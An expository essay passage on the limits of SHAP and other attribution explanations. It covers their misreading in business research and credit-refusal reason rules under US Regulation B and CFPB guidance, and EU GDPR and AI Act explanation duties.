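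### SHAP scores as findings about the world

Published research gives some idea of how analysts interpret the scores. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME. They found 150 that had used them to explain a model, 109 of them in leading journals. In 42% of the 150, the researchers used the scores to draw conclusions about the data and not just about the model, claiming, for example, that a feature had a positive effect on the outcome or mattered more than another. Some of the papers offered advice on what smartphone buyers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests.

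To test such conclusions, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data in which each feature had a known linear effect. The explanations often got the signs and the ranking of the effects wrong, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. The results worsened as the number of features grew.

For SHAP, part of the reason is that a score depends on how far a person is from the average. In the loan rule, income always counts in the applicant's favour, but someone who earns £48,000 when the average is £50,000 gets an income score of −2. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each score by the person's distance from the average, which here gives $-2/(48-50) = 1$, the model's true weight. The result is the same whichever group supplies the average, so a lender can't exploit the choice of group. But the correction is exact only for linear models, and it divides by almost zero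 for someone very close to the average. Combining SHAP with LIME did not help. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to propose hypotheses and then test them by other means.

A paper counted in the 42% may still have reached a true conclusion. A researcher who plots the SHAP scores for income against the incomes of many applicants will see the scores rise from negative to positive, and can correctly infer that the model favours higher incomes. The plot does not show whether income also helps people repay. The survey also covers only what researchers wrote, not whether readers such as hotel managers misspent money because of it.

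### A checklist for reporting attributions

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that rely on attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind the scores. They trace these assumptions to five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- what the input is compared with
- which path a method such as integrated gradients takes between the two
- which altered inputs count as nearby
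- what quantity a method passes backwards through a neural network.

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If each study reported its choices, a reader could tell whether two such explanations contradict each other or answer different questions. In the example with the mistyped record, stating whether the analyst supplied background data would be enough.

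Reporting would do less to prevent the mistakes that Ragodos and colleagues found, because a researcher can describe the value function accurately and still present the scores as effects on customers. Another limit is that the checklist is for people who write and read studies. Learning that the lender used "interventional values with 100 background rows" does not help a refused applicant.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

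The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, usually in a letter called an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, these must be the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes official comments on these rules in *Comment for 1002.9*.

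According to the comments, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough and the notice needn't add that it was too short. The lender must give the true reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit, as with the age of a car.

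The comments describe two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, using either the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. Any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these is also acceptable.

These comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Take the lender that gives one point per thousand of income and four points per year in the job, with a pass mark of 60. Suppose people who only just pass tend to have higher incomes and newer jobs than applicants in general.

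| | Points for income | Points for time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Average of all applicants | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Average of those who just passed | 54 | 6 | 60 |

Compared with all applicants, this person is 2 points short on income and 12 short on time in the job, so the main reason is "length of employment". Compared with those who just passed, the same person is 6 points short on income and 2 points ahead on time in the job, so the only reason is "income". Both notices would comply. An applicant who read the first notice might wait a year and qualify with 60 points, while one who read the second might change jobs, lose the 8 points and need a much higher income. The comments don't require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it made.

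In a scorecard like this one, which adds up points for separate factors, the official shortfalls are marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the comparison group serves as the background data. A lender with a boosted tree model has no separate points to compare, because the effect of income may depend on the loan amount. The lender could calculate SHAP scores instead, with either official group as the background data. If it supplied no background data, SHAP would use the training examples recorded in the trees, which may all be past borrowers. The applicant would then be compared with a group that matches neither official method, and "substantially similar" results are hard to define for a model without points.

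The applicant may also receive two sets of reasons. If a credit score from an outside agency contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. The comments state that these factors don't satisfy the duty to explain the lender's own decision. The applicant has to realise that the two lists describe different models.

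### The regulator's position on complex models

The CFPB has changed its position on complex models more than once. According to the law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a 2020 CFPB blog post described the existing rules as flexible enough for AI. The CFPB later added a disclaimer that the post was incomplete.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) was much stricter. It stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*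 (2024), covered the sample forms that lenders use for their notices.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives only general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies and cutting back enforcement. It does not argue that the circulars were wrong about complex models, and it describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". In the meantime, the CFPB does not intend to prioritise action against lenders that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

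Withdrawing guidance does not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. The CFPB has since amended the regulation itself, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that disproportionately harmed a protected group. In October 2026, two organisations sued over the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

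Lenders must therefore still give accurate reasons, but it is unclear what federal guidance now applies to complex models. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026 that holds lenders responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons even if their models are uninterpretable. This description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the article may refer to that one instead. The article mentions no test of when a post hoc explanation is accurate enough. The 2022 circular mentioned that some lenders may rely on post hoc explanation methods, but named no lender or method. Notices do not have to disclose the method, so collecting them would not reveal it either.

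Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions about customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

### Explanations and trade secrets in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

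The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The Court suggested that a company could meet the requirement by telling people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

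That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so Barocas and colleagues' objections to such advice apply here too. The ruling also leaves the company free to choose which of many possible changes to mention.

The Court held that a company can't refuse an explanation merely by claiming that its method is a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. This gives somebody other than the provider a chance to examine the method. However, an authority could recompute the explanation only if it received the model and the customer's data, rather than just a written description of the model.

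The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires suppliers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a bank, to interpret its output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

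The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. So there is no record yet of how banks comply with these duties.

The rules differ in what they assume about access and about the recipient.

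| Rule | Access it presupposes | Recipient it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The lender can identify the factors that counted most in its own model | An applicant who can tell from a factor's name what was wrong |
| Colorado's law | The bank can list all the data its AI used | A customer who can spot and prove an error |
| Data protection ruling | The company can describe what it actually did, and an authority or court can see disputed material | A person without technical training who may want to object |
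| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The supplier gives the bank enough information to interpret the output | Trained staff who can question the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The bank knows what part the system played in its decision | An affected person who knows to ask |

None of these rules gives the applicant access to the model. A bank that buys its model from a supplier may not have white-box access either, although it has to explain the decision.

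### Whether an explanation is enough to contest a decision

The Court of Justice linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest an automated decision. The information an applicant needs to contest a decision depends on what went wrong.

Suppose the lender's file shows two years in the job, but the true figure is three, which would have given the applicant a passing score of 60. A notice that gives "income" as the reason and a counterfactual that recommends earning £4,000 more both hide the error, although both correctly describe how the model treated the wrong data. A copy of the data, as in Colorado, would reveal the mistake without any explanation of the model.

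A copy of the data would not help an applicant who thinks the rule itself is unfair. Counting years in the current job, for example, could disadvantage people who have recently returned to work after caring for a child. To show this, the applicant would need approval rates for different groups, or evidence about whether time in the job predicts repayment equally well in each group. An explanation of one decision contains neither, but it may reveal that the lender counts time in the job, which gives the applicant a reason to ask for that evidence.

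An applicant who is given a false reason needs some way to check it against the model. A regulator with access to the model could do this, but only if someone asks it to.

The law specifies what lenders must send applicants, and notices show what they did send, but neither shows what applicants concluded. Complaint counts would not show how often applicants are misled either, because someone who believes a misleading reason has no cause to complain.
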